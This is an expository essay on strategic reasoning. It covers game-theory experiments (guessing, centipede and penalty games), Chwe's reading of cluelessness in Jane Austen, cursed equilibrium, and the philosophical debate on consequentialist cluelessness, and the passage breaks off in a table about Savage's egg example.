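The students were wrong about the models, both of which had guessed 50, but the mistake didn't hurt their results because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who guess 50. If the student guesses 0, the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who learned only that she had won would have no reason to change her mind about how language models play.

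The difference between 29 and 23 may be partly due to practice, because all the students played against people first. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several similar games before playing this one against people, so they had less left to learn. In those sessions the difference was only 4.1 and was not statistically significant, although guesses of 0 were still about three times as common against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the change mainly to students with high strategic ability, but they count 12 such students in one place and 17 in another, so this claim is uncertain. The models are also old now, and people may expect different things from newer ones.

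### Children's strategic reasoning

If strategic thinking develops without instruction, it should appear at a fairly regular age. Itai Sher, Melissa Koenig and Aldo Rustichini studied children aged 3 to 9 in *Children's Strategic Theory of Mind* (2014). By age 7, children anticipated competitive and deceptive moves by the other player. They chose the equilibrium move the first time they played a game that had a single definite one. When a game required them to be unpredictable, their play got closer to the equilibrium with experience, as adults' play did.

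Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo tested people from age 8 to adulthood on a game that required several steps of reasoning. In *Steps of Reasoning in Children and Adolescents* (2021), they report that equilibrium play became more common until about age 11 and then levelled off. Most participants either always found the equilibrium or found it only when their own best move didn't depend on anyone else's. Some of the youngest children always found it.

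The levelling off resembles what Harbaugh and his colleagues found for the consistency of children's choices. It counts against the idea that each additional year of school makes people better at strategy, but it doesn't show that the ability is untaught, and the same is true for consistency. The levelling off may occur only in games as simple as these.

*Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, by Eduardo Fe, David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2022), reports experiments with more than 700 children. Children who did well on tests of general cognitive ability played at higher levels, as did those who were good at working out what other people think and want. Older children changed how they played when they learned how able their opponent was. A good player of the guessing game needs this ability to adjust, which seems to develop later than the ability to find a best reply.

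People can play closer to equilibrium without being more skilled. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* reports that young children come closer to the self-interested equilibrium of the ultimatum game than older children, who care more about fairness. This difference does not show that children become worse at strategy as they grow up.

### Ability and repeated play

In an earlier paper, *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), Gill and Prowse had students play a guessing game ten times in the same group of three and compared those with higher and lower scores on a test of abstract reasoning. The higher scorers guessed closer to equilibrium and earned more. They also reasoned further when their opponents were more able, while the lower scorers did not adjust.

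Alaoui and Penta point out that people with higher test scores learned faster, but scores were not related to how people played at the beginning. This fits the view that strategic thinking is a skill. But players saw the result of every round, and people choosing a career or negotiating a divorce usually don't get that kind of feedback.

### Backward induction and the centipede game

Players who take turns in a game can plan by backward induction. They work out what will happen at the last move, then what the player moving just before that should do, and so on back to the beginning. An agent with circular preferences used this method to avoid a simple money pump. In a game against somebody else, she also has to assume that her opponent will choose rationally at later moves.

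*Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* describes a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide $200. If the second player refuses, he makes a counteroffer, but by then only $50 is left. He can't get more than $50 by refusing, so the first player need not offer him more. People tend to start by offering half the money, but with repeated play they learn to offer $50. They may have worked backwards from the end, or just discovered that lower offers succeed.

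The centipede game is a much harder test. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can either stop the game or pass. Passing increases the total amount of money but reduces the share of the player who passes if the other stops next. This is a typical set of payoffs:

| Move | Who decides | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Bob's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 2 | 8 |
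| 3 | Ann | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Bob | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | Ann | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Bob | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

At move 6, Bob gets 128 if he stops and 64 if he passes, so he should stop. Ann can foresee this, so she should stop at move 5 and get 64, because passing would leave her with 32. Bob should therefore stop at move 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Ann should stop immediately and take 4, although she would get 256 and Bob 64 if they both passed every time.

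Students rarely stop at the first move of the centipede game. To see whether experts in thinking ahead would be different, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had chess players play it at tournaments. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), they report that 69% of the chess players who moved first stopped immediately, including every grandmaster among them. In a laboratory experiment that followed, students stopped immediately about 3% of the time against other students, and about 30% of the time when they knew their opponents were chess players.

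Facing a different opponent can't have increased the students' reasoning ability tenfold. They must have expected chess players to stop early, so at least some students who pass against each other do so because of what they expect the other student to do.

Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff ran a similar experiment with chess players at tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. *Checkmate* (2011) reports that only about 4% of the players stopped immediately, and none of the grandmasters did. They also played Race to 100, a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 is certain to win, because her opponent can only get it to between 91 and 99. By the same reasoning, she should aim for 80, 70 and so on back to 10.

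Many of the chess players solved Race to 100, but those who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game. Levitt and his colleagues argue that the centipede game is a bad test of backward induction, and that Race to 100 is a good one because a player in a winning position does not need to trust her opponent's rationality.

They are right about the centipede game. Suppose Ann plans to pass at move 1 and stop at move 3. If Bob passes with probability *q*, she can expect 16*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than the 4 she gets by stopping at move 1 whenever *q* is above 1/7. So if she thinks more than one opponent in seven will pass, she should pass too, even if she understands backward induction perfectly. A chess player who passes may therefore understand backward induction and have judged her opponent correctly.

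This may also help explain why the two experiments differed so much. If most players in a tournament hall expect each other to stop, stopping is sensible, but passing can become the better choice if they expect slightly more players to pass. Differences in the instructions, or in how well the players knew each other, might have been enough. Neither experiment establishes which result is typical of chess players. Race to 100 is better evidence of their skill, and shows that many of them can reason backwards outside chess. It doesn't show that chess taught them to, since people who are good at thinking ahead may be more likely to take up chess.

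### Footballers and unpredictable play

In other games, players need to avoid being predictable. A footballer taking a penalty must choose a side, and the goalkeeper usually has to choose one before seeing where the ball is going. Suppose the kicker's chances of scoring are as follows:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 60% | 95% |
| Kick right | 90% | 70% |

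If the kicker always chose the same side, the goalkeeper would go that way every time. In equilibrium, the kicker chooses left with probability 4/11 (about 36%), and the goalkeeper goes left with probability 5/11 (about 45%). The kicker then scores about 79% of the time on either side, so neither player can gain by changing. The order of the kicks must also be unpredictable. A kicker who went left on every third penalty would have nearly the right proportions, but goalkeepers would soon notice the pattern.

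In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Palacios-Huerta examined more than a thousand penalties from professional matches. As the theory requires, kickers scored about equally often on both sides and followed no predictable pattern. He and Volij then had professional footballers and students play a card game in a laboratory, with the same structure as a penalty kick. They report in *Experientia Docet* (2008) that the professionals played very close to equilibrium and the students did not. The professionals also did better than the students in a card game that was new to both groups.

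If this result is right, the footballers learned something general on the pitch, because they could use it in a task unrelated to football. That would be more transfer than most of the training studies found. It would also be surprising, since many earlier experiments found that people are bad at behaving randomly and tend to switch too often between options.

Levitt, List and David Reiley looked for the same effect in American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), they report that none of the four groups played close to equilibrium. They think the most likely explanation is that professionals can be unpredictable in their own game but can't transfer this skill to an unfamiliar one.

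The two sets of footballers came from different countries, so both results could be correct. But in *Does Experience Teach?*, John Wooders (2010) reanalysed the original data and found that the professionals' play was less random than it first appeared. Players who chose a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second half. Their overall proportions were close to equilibrium, but an opponent who noticed the imbalance could have exploited it. The proportions also varied less between players than they would have if everyone had chosen at random. In these respects, the students were closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

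Wooders's analysis removes much of the reason to believe that footballers have a general skill they can use in laboratory games. It doesn't affect the evidence from real penalties, where the same professionals have years of practice, strong incentives, and opponents who study their habits. The poker players are perhaps the clearest case of a skill that doesn't transfer to new settings. They bluff unpredictably for a living, but their play was still far from equilibrium when the cards and rules were new to them.

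## Strategic cluelessness as a failure to see that others will respond

The players in these experiments knew they had opponents, even when they misjudged them. In everyday life, people sometimes plan as if nobody else could respond, which Michael Chwe calls cluelessness. (Philosophers use the same word for having no adequate basis for judging which option has better overall consequences.) In *Jane Austen, Game Theorist* (2013), he argues that Austen systematically studied strategic thinking in her six novels and also explained why some people don't do it.

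### General Tilney's mistake

One of the main examples in *Economics, Game Theory and Jane Austen* (Chwe, 2013) comes from *Northanger Abbey*. General Tilney thinks that Catherine Morland is an heiress and invites her to stay, hoping that his son Henry will marry her. When he finds out that she isn't rich, he sends her home without even a servant to accompany her. Henry is indignant and feels bound to Catherine by honour as well as affection. He visits her to make sure she got home safely, and while he is there he proposes.

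Some invented payoffs show what the General overlooks.

| What the General does | What Henry does | Worth to the General | Worth to Henry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expels Catherine | Obeys his father | 10 | 3 |
| Expels Catherine | Proposes to her | 0 | 8 |
| Tolerates Catherine | Carries on as before | 4 | 6 |

The General compares 10 with 4 and expels Catherine, because he never asks what Henry will do. He could instead reason backwards. Once Catherine has gone, Henry gets 8 from proposing and only 3 from obeying, so he will propose. Expelling her is therefore worth 0 to the General, and he should put up with her and get 4. Even if he is unsure what Henry will do, he should expel her only if he thinks the probability *p* that Henry will obey is above 0.4, because expelling her is worth 10*p*.

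The expulsion also changes what Henry wants. A week earlier, defying his father to propose to Catherine might have been worth only 2 to him, less than obeying. So it would not have been enough for the General to know what Henry wanted before the expulsion. He also had to consider how expelling Catherine would make Henry feel.

### How cluelessness differs from other mistakes

The General isn't stupid, since he had already made a fairly elaborate plan to marry his son to a fortune. He also has the information he needs. He knows that Henry likes Catherine, because he has been encouraging it, and that Henry has his own income.

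Cluelessness also differs from shallow reasoning about other people. In level-*k* terms, someone who guesses 33 in the guessing game has a crude theory of the other players, whereas a clueless person has none. Chwe (2005), in *Rational Choice and the Humanities*, illustrates this with an African-American folktale in which a slave asks his master how many pigeons are left on a branch if there are three and you shoot one. The master says two, but the answer is none, because the other two fly away. The master subtracts correctly but treats the pigeons as objects that won't react to the shot.

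In another of the tales, Brer Rabbit makes the opposite mistake and treats an object as someone who will respond to threats. He finds a figure made of tar blocking his path, asks it to move, threatens it, hits it, and gets stuck. Chwe points out that he could have walked around it.

From the outside, cluelessness can be hard to distinguish from a false belief. If the General had thought about Henry and been 90% sure that he would obey, he would have valued the expulsion at 9 and done the same thing. Austen, whom Chwe quotes, explains that the General was used to giving the law in his family and was "prepared for no reluctance". That could describe a man who never considered Henry's response, or one who had learned from years of obedience to expect more of it. One way to tell would be to ask him beforehand what Henry will do. If he sees the danger at once and changes his mind, he could think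 strategically all along but didn't. If he says confidently that Henry will obey, the problem is his belief about his son.

### How Austen's heroines learn

First Things' *Jane Austen and Game Theory* quotes a draft in which Chwe describes Austen's six novels as chronicles of how a young woman learns strategic thinking, in some cases from childhood. At the beginning of *Northanger Abbey*, Catherine takes people at their word, and she is puzzled when the General says one thing and means another. Emma Woodhouse is much more confident. She plans for her friend Harriet to marry Mr Elton, although Mr Knightley warns her that Mr Elton won't marry a woman without money, and Mr Knightley's brother warns her that Mr Elton may be interested in Emma herself. She believes neither of them until Mr Elton proposes to her, and then admits that the brothers had "penetration", one of Austen's words for strategic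 thinking.

Emma thinks constantly about what other people will do, so she isn't clueless in Chwe's strict sense, but she is often wrong. Her mistakes fit the skill view quite well, since she improves after painful and unambiguous feedback.

*Folk Game Theory* (Chwe, 2011) argues that marginalised people develop this skill because wrong predictions can harm them so much. People in dominant positions need it less, because others already seem to them to behave as they should. Galek (2014), who reviewed the book, adds that Austen's heroines plan in order to survive in a society where women depend on men, while powerful characters like General Tilney and Lady Catherine often have the worst blind spots.

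In *Pride and Prejudice*, Lady Catherine de Bourgh hears that her nephew Darcy may marry Elizabeth Bennet. She visits Elizabeth and demands a promise never to accept him, which Elizabeth refuses to give. Lady Catherine then complains to Darcy about the refusal. Elizabeth has already turned him down once, but he knows that if she were still determined not to marry him, she would have told his aunt so. The complaint therefore gives him hope, and he proposes again.

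According to *Jane Austen, Game Theorist and Strategic Thinker* (Jane Austen's World, 2013), Chwe thinks high-status people in the novels have difficulty understanding that low-status people can think strategically. Lady Catherine is an imperfect example because her worst mistake is about how Darcy will interpret the news, and he is not her inferior. Elizabeth isn't using Lady Catherine to send a message either, since she expects her to turn Darcy against the match.

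### Chwe's explanations

Chwe finds five explanations of cluelessness in Austen. They can be roughly divided by whether they treat cluelessness as a trait, a lack of practice or something people have a motive for, though he doesn't sort them this way.

| Explanation | How it works | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of natural ability | Some people attend to numbers, visual detail, literal meaning and rank, and miss what others want | Trait |
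| Social distance | Men know too little about women, or the young about the old, to imagine their point of view | Missing practice |
| Excessive self-reference | People assume that nobody else likes what they dislike | Missing practice |
| Status | Superiors are not supposed to enter the minds of inferiors, and not having to is a privilege | Motive |
| Presumption sometimes works | Someone who can make another person desire him doesn't need to know what she wanted before | Motive |

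These explanations make different predictions. A person who lacks the ability should be clueless with everybody. If she only lacks practice, she should improve as she gets to know the people concerned, and if she has a motive for being clueless, she should become less so once it harms her enough. General Tilney schemed earlier, which suggests that he has the ability, and he has known Henry since Henry was born, so he doesn't seem to lack practice. That leaves a motive, or perhaps a habit of command that had always worked before.

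Chwe connects the first explanation with traits often associated with autism. This is speculative, because it depends on diagnosing fictional characters. It may also confuse intuition with strategic thinking, since someone who can't easily sense what others want may still be able to work it out. Chwe himself says in *Gaming Mr. Darcy* (2013) that a formal, non-intuitive way of looking at people can be valuable.

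His chapter *Real-World Cluelessness* adds more explanations. Thinking about others takes effort, and some people may be too lazy to do it. Entering another person's mind also requires imagining being in their body, which people of higher status may find repulsive if that person has lower status. Cluelessness can improve a person's bargaining position, and it can protect them from the empathy that entering another mind might make unavoidable. All of these are motives, though people need not be aware of them.

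The remaining explanation is that people with little talent for strategic thinking may prefer hierarchies, because they can use rank to decide how to treat everyone. If so, hierarchies may attract clueless people as well as make people clueless, and finding many clueless people in high positions would not show that power made them so.

The Key Reporter's *Jane Austen, Game Theorist* describes cluelessness as the "willful avoidance" of strategic thinking. That fits the explanations that involve a motive, but someone who has never practiced strategic thinking isn't avoiding it.

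Avoidance can also lead to losses. Chwe retells a true story about a slaveholder who kept his slaves half starved. One of them killed seven of the slaveholder's hogs with a mallet, and the others told him that the animals had died of "malitis". He was afraid to eat the meat, so he gave it all to them. Chwe thinks the slaveholder would at least have wondered whether they were lying if he had thought them capable of strategy, and that he may have found it revolting to imagine himself in their place.

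### When cluelessness pays

A simple example shows how the chapter's counterintuitive claim about bargaining could be true. Ann and Bob have to agree on how to divide 100, or neither gets anything. Ann demands 80, and it never occurs to her that Bob might refuse. He can't get more by threatening to walk away, because she takes no notice of threats. He accepts, since 20 is better than nothing. If she had thought about what he might do, he could have held out for 50.

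Ann's cluelessness helps her only because Bob knows about it and thinks strategically. If he is clueless and also demands 80, they both get nothing.

Someone can also gain by appearing not to understand her situation. In Patricia McKissack's story *Flossie & the Fox*, a girl carrying eggs meets a fox and keeps insisting that he hasn't proved he is one. Chwe models this as a game. The fox gains 8 if he takes the eggs without a fight and loses 12 if she fights back. A girl who knows he is a fox will let him have the eggs, since a fight would hurt her more than losing them. But a girl who thinks he may be a squirrel will fight. If the fox thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of girl, attacking is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 to him, so he leaves her alone. Flossie does know he is a fox, and she does well because she has thought carefully about what he will infer.

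Misreading people can also have benefits. Chwe describes a study of courtship by Martie Haselton and David Buss (2000), who found that men tended to overestimate women's interest in sex and women tended to underestimate men's interest in commitment. Haselton argues that each sex makes the error that does it less harm. For instance, a man may lose more by missing a chance than by being refused. Chwe suggests that these errors might even make relationships more stable, if men work harder to overcome women's scepticism. But having biased beliefs about other people is different from not thinking about them.

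### Falluja and other real cases

Chwe's longest example from outside fiction is the American attack on the Iraqi city of Falluja in 2004. That March, insurgents there killed four American security contractors, and a crowd hung two of the bodies from a bridge. Marines attacked the city a few days later, causing outrage across Iraq. Within weeks the Americans pulled back and handed control to a local force that could not keep the insurgents out. Chwe also argues that the wider insurgency should not have surprised American leaders, because anyone who imagined being an Iraqi commander would have seen that fighting American forces conventionally was futile.

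The resemblance to General Tilney is clear, but not everyone on the American side was clueless. James Conway, the Marine general in charge, later said that his command had wanted to let the situation settle, to avoid appearing to attack out of revenge. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the leaders who ordered the attack ignored the likely reaction, or foresaw it and thought it more important to look resolute at home.

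The Vietnam War raises a similar problem. Chwe quotes Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the war, as saying that the United States saw things as the Soviets did in the Cuban missile crisis but didn't know the Vietnamese well enough to empathise with them. McNamara blames social distance, which more contact might have reduced. Chwe suspects that American leaders found it harder to imagine being Vietnamese than to imagine being Russian, and both explanations fit what happened.

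Chwe cites a possible example from business, Clayton Christensen's finding that leading companies often underestimate competitors who start with cheap, poor products and gradually improve them. If this is cluelessness, competition has not eliminated it. However, these companies might have been right to ignore most such competitors, and we remember only the competitors that succeeded.

### Davis's criticisms

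The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his *Review of Jane Austen, Game Theorist*, finds much of value in Chwe's book but thinks its central thesis is a half-truth. He objects, among other things, that Chwe misreads particular scenes. For example, Chwe argues that calculation comes naturally to Austen's characters, and cites Lady Lucas, who starts working out how long her neighbour Mr Bennet will live as soon as her daughter is engaged to his heir. Chwe takes her quickness as a sign of joy, but Davis replies that Austen means us to find it contemptible.

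Davis is even less convinced by Chwe's tentative suggestion that Lydia Bennet's elopement with Wickham might be a successful strategy. In an interview reported by Jane Austen's World, Chwe suggests that Lydia may realise her family will solve the problem once she has created a crisis. Davis calls this reading impossible. Lydia could reasonably expect Wickham to seduce and abandon her. She escapes only because Darcy finds him and bribes him to marry her, which she had no reason to expect.

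With this method, an interpreter who knows how a story ends can usually describe a lucky character as a good strategist and an unlucky one as clueless. To avoid this, we have to judge the characters by what they could have foreseen. By that standard, General Tilney is still a good example of strategic cluelessness and Lydia is a bad one.

Davis also objects to Chwe's account of preference. Mr Knightley says that a man can always do his duty if he chooses, and duty isn't among the alternatives to preference that Chwe considers. Chwe can answer that a dutiful man prefers to do his duty. But Davis points out that emotion, rules and social pressure could then count as preferences too, so Chwe could no longer claim that Austen favours preference over them. The redescription of Maurice's holidays raised the same difficulty, because describing the options more finely saved the theory by removing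 its content.

Davis thinks that Austen values goodness more than strategy. Mrs Jennings in *Sense and Sensibility* is as silly at the end as at the beginning, but she wins the heroines' respect through her kindness, and she needs no cunning to see what is right. Davis attributes the many examples in Chwe's book largely to selection, because a game theorist notices the strategic parts of a novel. Someone who cared about music could collect as many passages about music. (Chwe identifies about 50 "strategic manipulations" in Austen, according to an article excerpted on Isegoria.)

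These are good reasons to doubt that Austen set out to write a treatise on game theory. They don't refute Chwe's account of cluelessness, which could be true of real people whatever Austen intended. But novels can't establish it either, since the novelist decides what happens to the clueless characters.

### Power and perspective-taking

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006) tested whether power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. They then asked each person to draw a capital E on their own forehead. Some people draw it so that an onlooker can read it, while others draw it as if reading it from inside their own head, so that it looks backwards to everybody else. A third of the people who had remembered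 having power drew it backwards, compared with 12% of the others.

That experiment had fewer than 60 participants. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated ten psychological studies at 20 universities and online. It included the forehead task, with about 3,000 participants, and found essentially no effect, so we should not rely on the original result.

The failed replication tested people who spent a few minutes remembering a time when they were in charge, so it is weaker evidence about someone like Lady Catherine, who has given orders all her life. The kind of superiority also matters. Steven Blader, Aiwa Shirako and Ya-Ru Chen (2016) distinguished power, or control over things other people need, from status, or other people's respect. In their experiments, power made people worse at taking another's perspective, but status made them better. If that is right, Chwe's explanation may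 apply to General Tilney's control over his family but not to high social standing in itself.

Talaifar (2020) reports that people of low status and power understand others more than others understand them, and that people with low self-esteem have insight into people with high self-esteem, but not the reverse. This is roughly what Chwe would expect. But powerful people may also be easier to understand, since they can safely say what they want, while their subordinates have reasons to hide it. A servant could then understand her master better than he understands her even if he tried just as hard.

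### Cursed equilibrium

Chwe says modern game theory doesn't try to explain cluelessness. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin had already modelled something close to it in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005). Their players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but neglect what those actions reveal about the others' knowledge.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 2,000 to the seller and 3,000 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. The price is 1,000, and only the seller knows whether the car is good. He will offer to sell it only if it is bad, so the buyer should refuse.

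A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers sell half the time, but she thinks their decision to sell has nothing to do with the quality of the car. She values any car on offer at 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500 and buys it. Eyster and Rabin also allow for partial neglect, which they measure with a number χ between 0 and 1. In this example, the buyer thinks the chance of getting a good car is χ/2, so she values the car at 1,500χ and buys it if χ is more than two thirds. If χ is 0, the model is the same as ordinary equilibrium theory.

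General Tilney makes this kind of mistake before his more famous one. John Thorpe tells him that Catherine is rich, exaggerating because he hopes to marry her himself, and then tells him that she is poor after she has rejected him. The General believes him both times without asking why Thorpe is saying it.

But a cursed player isn't completely clueless, since she knows that other people choose and even how often they make each choice. The model also describes the neglect without explaining it, because a high χ could come from a lack of ability, practice or effort.

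Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In a 1991 experiment, Sheryl Ball, Max Bazerman and John Carroll had business students bid for a company whose owner knew its value, which was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company was worth 50% more to the bidder than to the owner. The owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to him. Such companies are worth 30 to him on average and 45 to the bidder, so this seemingly sensible bid loses an average of 15 when accepted. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason. The students played 20 rounds and saw the result of each, but very few learned to stop bidding. The feedback was immediate and accurate but noisy, because a bid of 60 makes a profit whenever the company is worth between 40 and 60 to its owner.

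### Films that critics haven't seen

Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked for the same neglect among filmgoers. Studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold it. If audiences reasoned fully about this choice, withholding a film would be nearly pointless. Suppose that film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that studios withhold every film below 50. Audiences would then expect a withheld film to be about 25, so any studio with a better film than that would benefit from showing it to critics. The films still withheld would average 12.5, and the same reasoning would repeat until studios withheld only the very worst films.

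In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown and his colleagues studied 1,303 films widely released in the United States. They report that films withheld from critics earned 10–30% more at the box office than expected from their quality and other characteristics. People who saw these films also tended to be disappointed, which suggests that they had expected better. In a companion paper, the researchers found that a model in which people take only a few steps of reasoning fitted the data better than an equilibrium model did.

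Studios choose which films to withhold, so the researchers could not rule out every other explanation. For instance, a studio may be more likely to withhold a horror film with a popular star if it knows that fans will come whatever critics say. Brown and his colleagues allowed for many differences between films, but a studio knows things about its films that they could not measure. The disappointment is harder to explain this way, since fans who knew what they were getting should not have been let down.

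If audiences did overlook the missing reviews, Chwe's explanations based on status don't help much, because there is no reason to think that filmgoers look down on film studios. Lack of effort is more plausible, since a bad film wastes only a few dollars and an evening. Audiences may also lack useful feedback, since someone who sees a bad film may never find out that the studio had kept it from critics, and so has little chance to learn what a missing review means.

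## When the consequences of a choice cannot be foreseen

General Tilney could have foreseen that Henry would propose, and a filmgoer who noticed a missing review could have worked out what it meant. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to describe a different problem. A clueless person may reason perfectly about probabilities and other people and still be unable to tell which option has the better overall consequences, because nobody has the information she would need.

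Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells Johann Kühberger's story that, as a boy, he saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, but it wasn't a bad decision, because nothing Kühberger could have known at the time counted against it.

### Lenman's argument

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) argues that a great many of our acts have consequences as hard to foresee as those of the rescue. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives an everyday example. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. You both get home slightly later than you would have, and on the way you briefly delay other people, who then delay others. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child will be born, who will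 do different things and have different descendants.

Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument, which starts from the premise that the foreseeable consequences of most morally important acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences. If the actual consequences determine what is right, we can hardly ever tell whether someone has acted rightly. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that also changed who was born afterwards. But we can tell these things, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

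Greaves points out that the problem also affects anyone who thinks consequences matter to some extent. But it depends on what the agent cares about. Someone who wants only to be comfortable for the next ten years need not worry about effects centuries from now.

Greaves rejects the idea that the effects of an act die away over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects cancel out. If each of 100 later effects is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total will on average be about 8 away from zero. With 10,000 effects, it will be about 80 away.

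### Simple and complex cases

Lenman's argument is much weaker if we judge acts by their expected consequences. Suppose that helping the old woman is worth 1, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that helping her will lead to the birth of a tyrant, an outcome worth minus a billion. That risk lowers the expected value of helping by 1,000. But walking past her carries the same risk, so helping is still better by 1. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The actual result may depend almost entirely on effects that nobody can foresee, but those effects give us no reason to prefer either option.

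Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, you could treat "red" and "not red" as equally likely and give red a probability of 1/2, or treat ten colours as equally likely and give it 1/10.

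Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who rejected all such reasoning could not criticise a person who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping old women produces tyrants. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that any practical rationality is impossible without it.

Other cases are harder, such as giving out bed nets. Bed nets save children from malaria, which may change the size of the population. More children survive, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Mogensen reports conflicting findings on how far the drop in births offsets the increase in survival. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might use up more resources. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where we have specific reasons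 to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because two arguments can both be inconclusive without being equally strong.

In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) connects the distinction to how easily a causal link breaks. Helping the old woman leads to a particular birth only if countless other things also happen exactly as they do. Smoking, by contrast, causes lung cancer in people with many different genes and histories. Friederich argues that cluelessness is typically complex when we have reason to expect a sturdy link, like the one between smoking and lung cancer.

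He also points out that the probabilities in simple cases aren't exactly equal, since someone who helps the old woman is slightly more likely to fall in love with her son. He therefore requires only that we have no reason to think one option's unforeseeable effects would be substantially better. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction altogether and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. But there seems to be a real difference between the old woman and the bed nets, even if some cases fall in between.

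### When the evidence supports only a range

Suppose an act gains 10 if a certain event occurs and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, the act's expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. If the evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from −2 to 2. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the act could be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on *p*.

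Many philosophers represent this state of belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The agent then can't rank the act against doing nothing, which is different from thinking the two equally good. If she thought them equally good, a small bonus would make her prefer the act. But adding 1 to the act's payoff in every outcome puts its expected value between −1 and 3, so she still can't rank the two.

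Neither option has the highest expected utility, so she can't choose by maximising it. She could adopt a precise probability anyway. If she settles on 0.52, the act has an expected utility of 0.4 and she should do it, but if her neighbour settles on 0.48, it has an expected utility of −0.4 and he should do nothing. Both maximise expected utility given their own beliefs, although they have the same evidence and differ only in the number they picked. Greaves thinks adopting a precise probability may turn out to be the correct response. Mogensen thinks a precise probability badly understates how uncertain we are about something like the effects of bed nets.

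Mogensen discusses an argument for precision by the philosopher Adam Elga. To adapt its numbers to this example, suppose someone offers the agent the original act as a bet, and then a second bet that pays 11 if the event doesn't occur and costs 9 if it does. The second bet is worth between −1 and 3, so she seems free to refuse either one. But accepting both guarantees her a gain of 1, and anyone with a precise probability would accept at least one. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's argument. If the agent knows that both bets are coming, she can also avoid the problem by treating them as a single decision.

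On a more permissive view, she may do either. Mogensen argues that we can't rule out the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option is better at every probability in the set. He applies the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that under this rule, even a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity, because the unforeseeable effects could outweigh the lives saved. He admits he can't prove that the evidence is ambiguous enough for this, and relies largely on intuition.

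Many people would say instead that the donor should set aside the effects she is clueless about and save the child. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory. In a simplified example from the paper, the malaria donation is worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8 if she gives to the malaria charity. Overall, the wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6, while the malaria donation is worth anything from −60 to 15. If she sets future people aside, she compares 10 with 1 and gives to the malaria charity.

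The main objection is that this method can produce circular rankings, as these invented numbers show:

| Charity | Value for people now | Expected value for future people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | Between −20 and 20 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

When the donor compares A with B, she is clueless about future people, so she counts only people alive now and prefers A. For the same reason, she prefers B to C. But she isn't clueless about future people when she compares A with C, so she counts everyone and prefers C, by 11 to 3. Her preferences form a cycle, which seems to expose her to a money pump. Kollin and colleagues accept such cycles, but argue that a version of their method for sequences of choices avoids the pump.

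### Small worlds

Each of these responses assumes that the agent already has a list of events and outcomes, but someone has to draw up that list. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage gives the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
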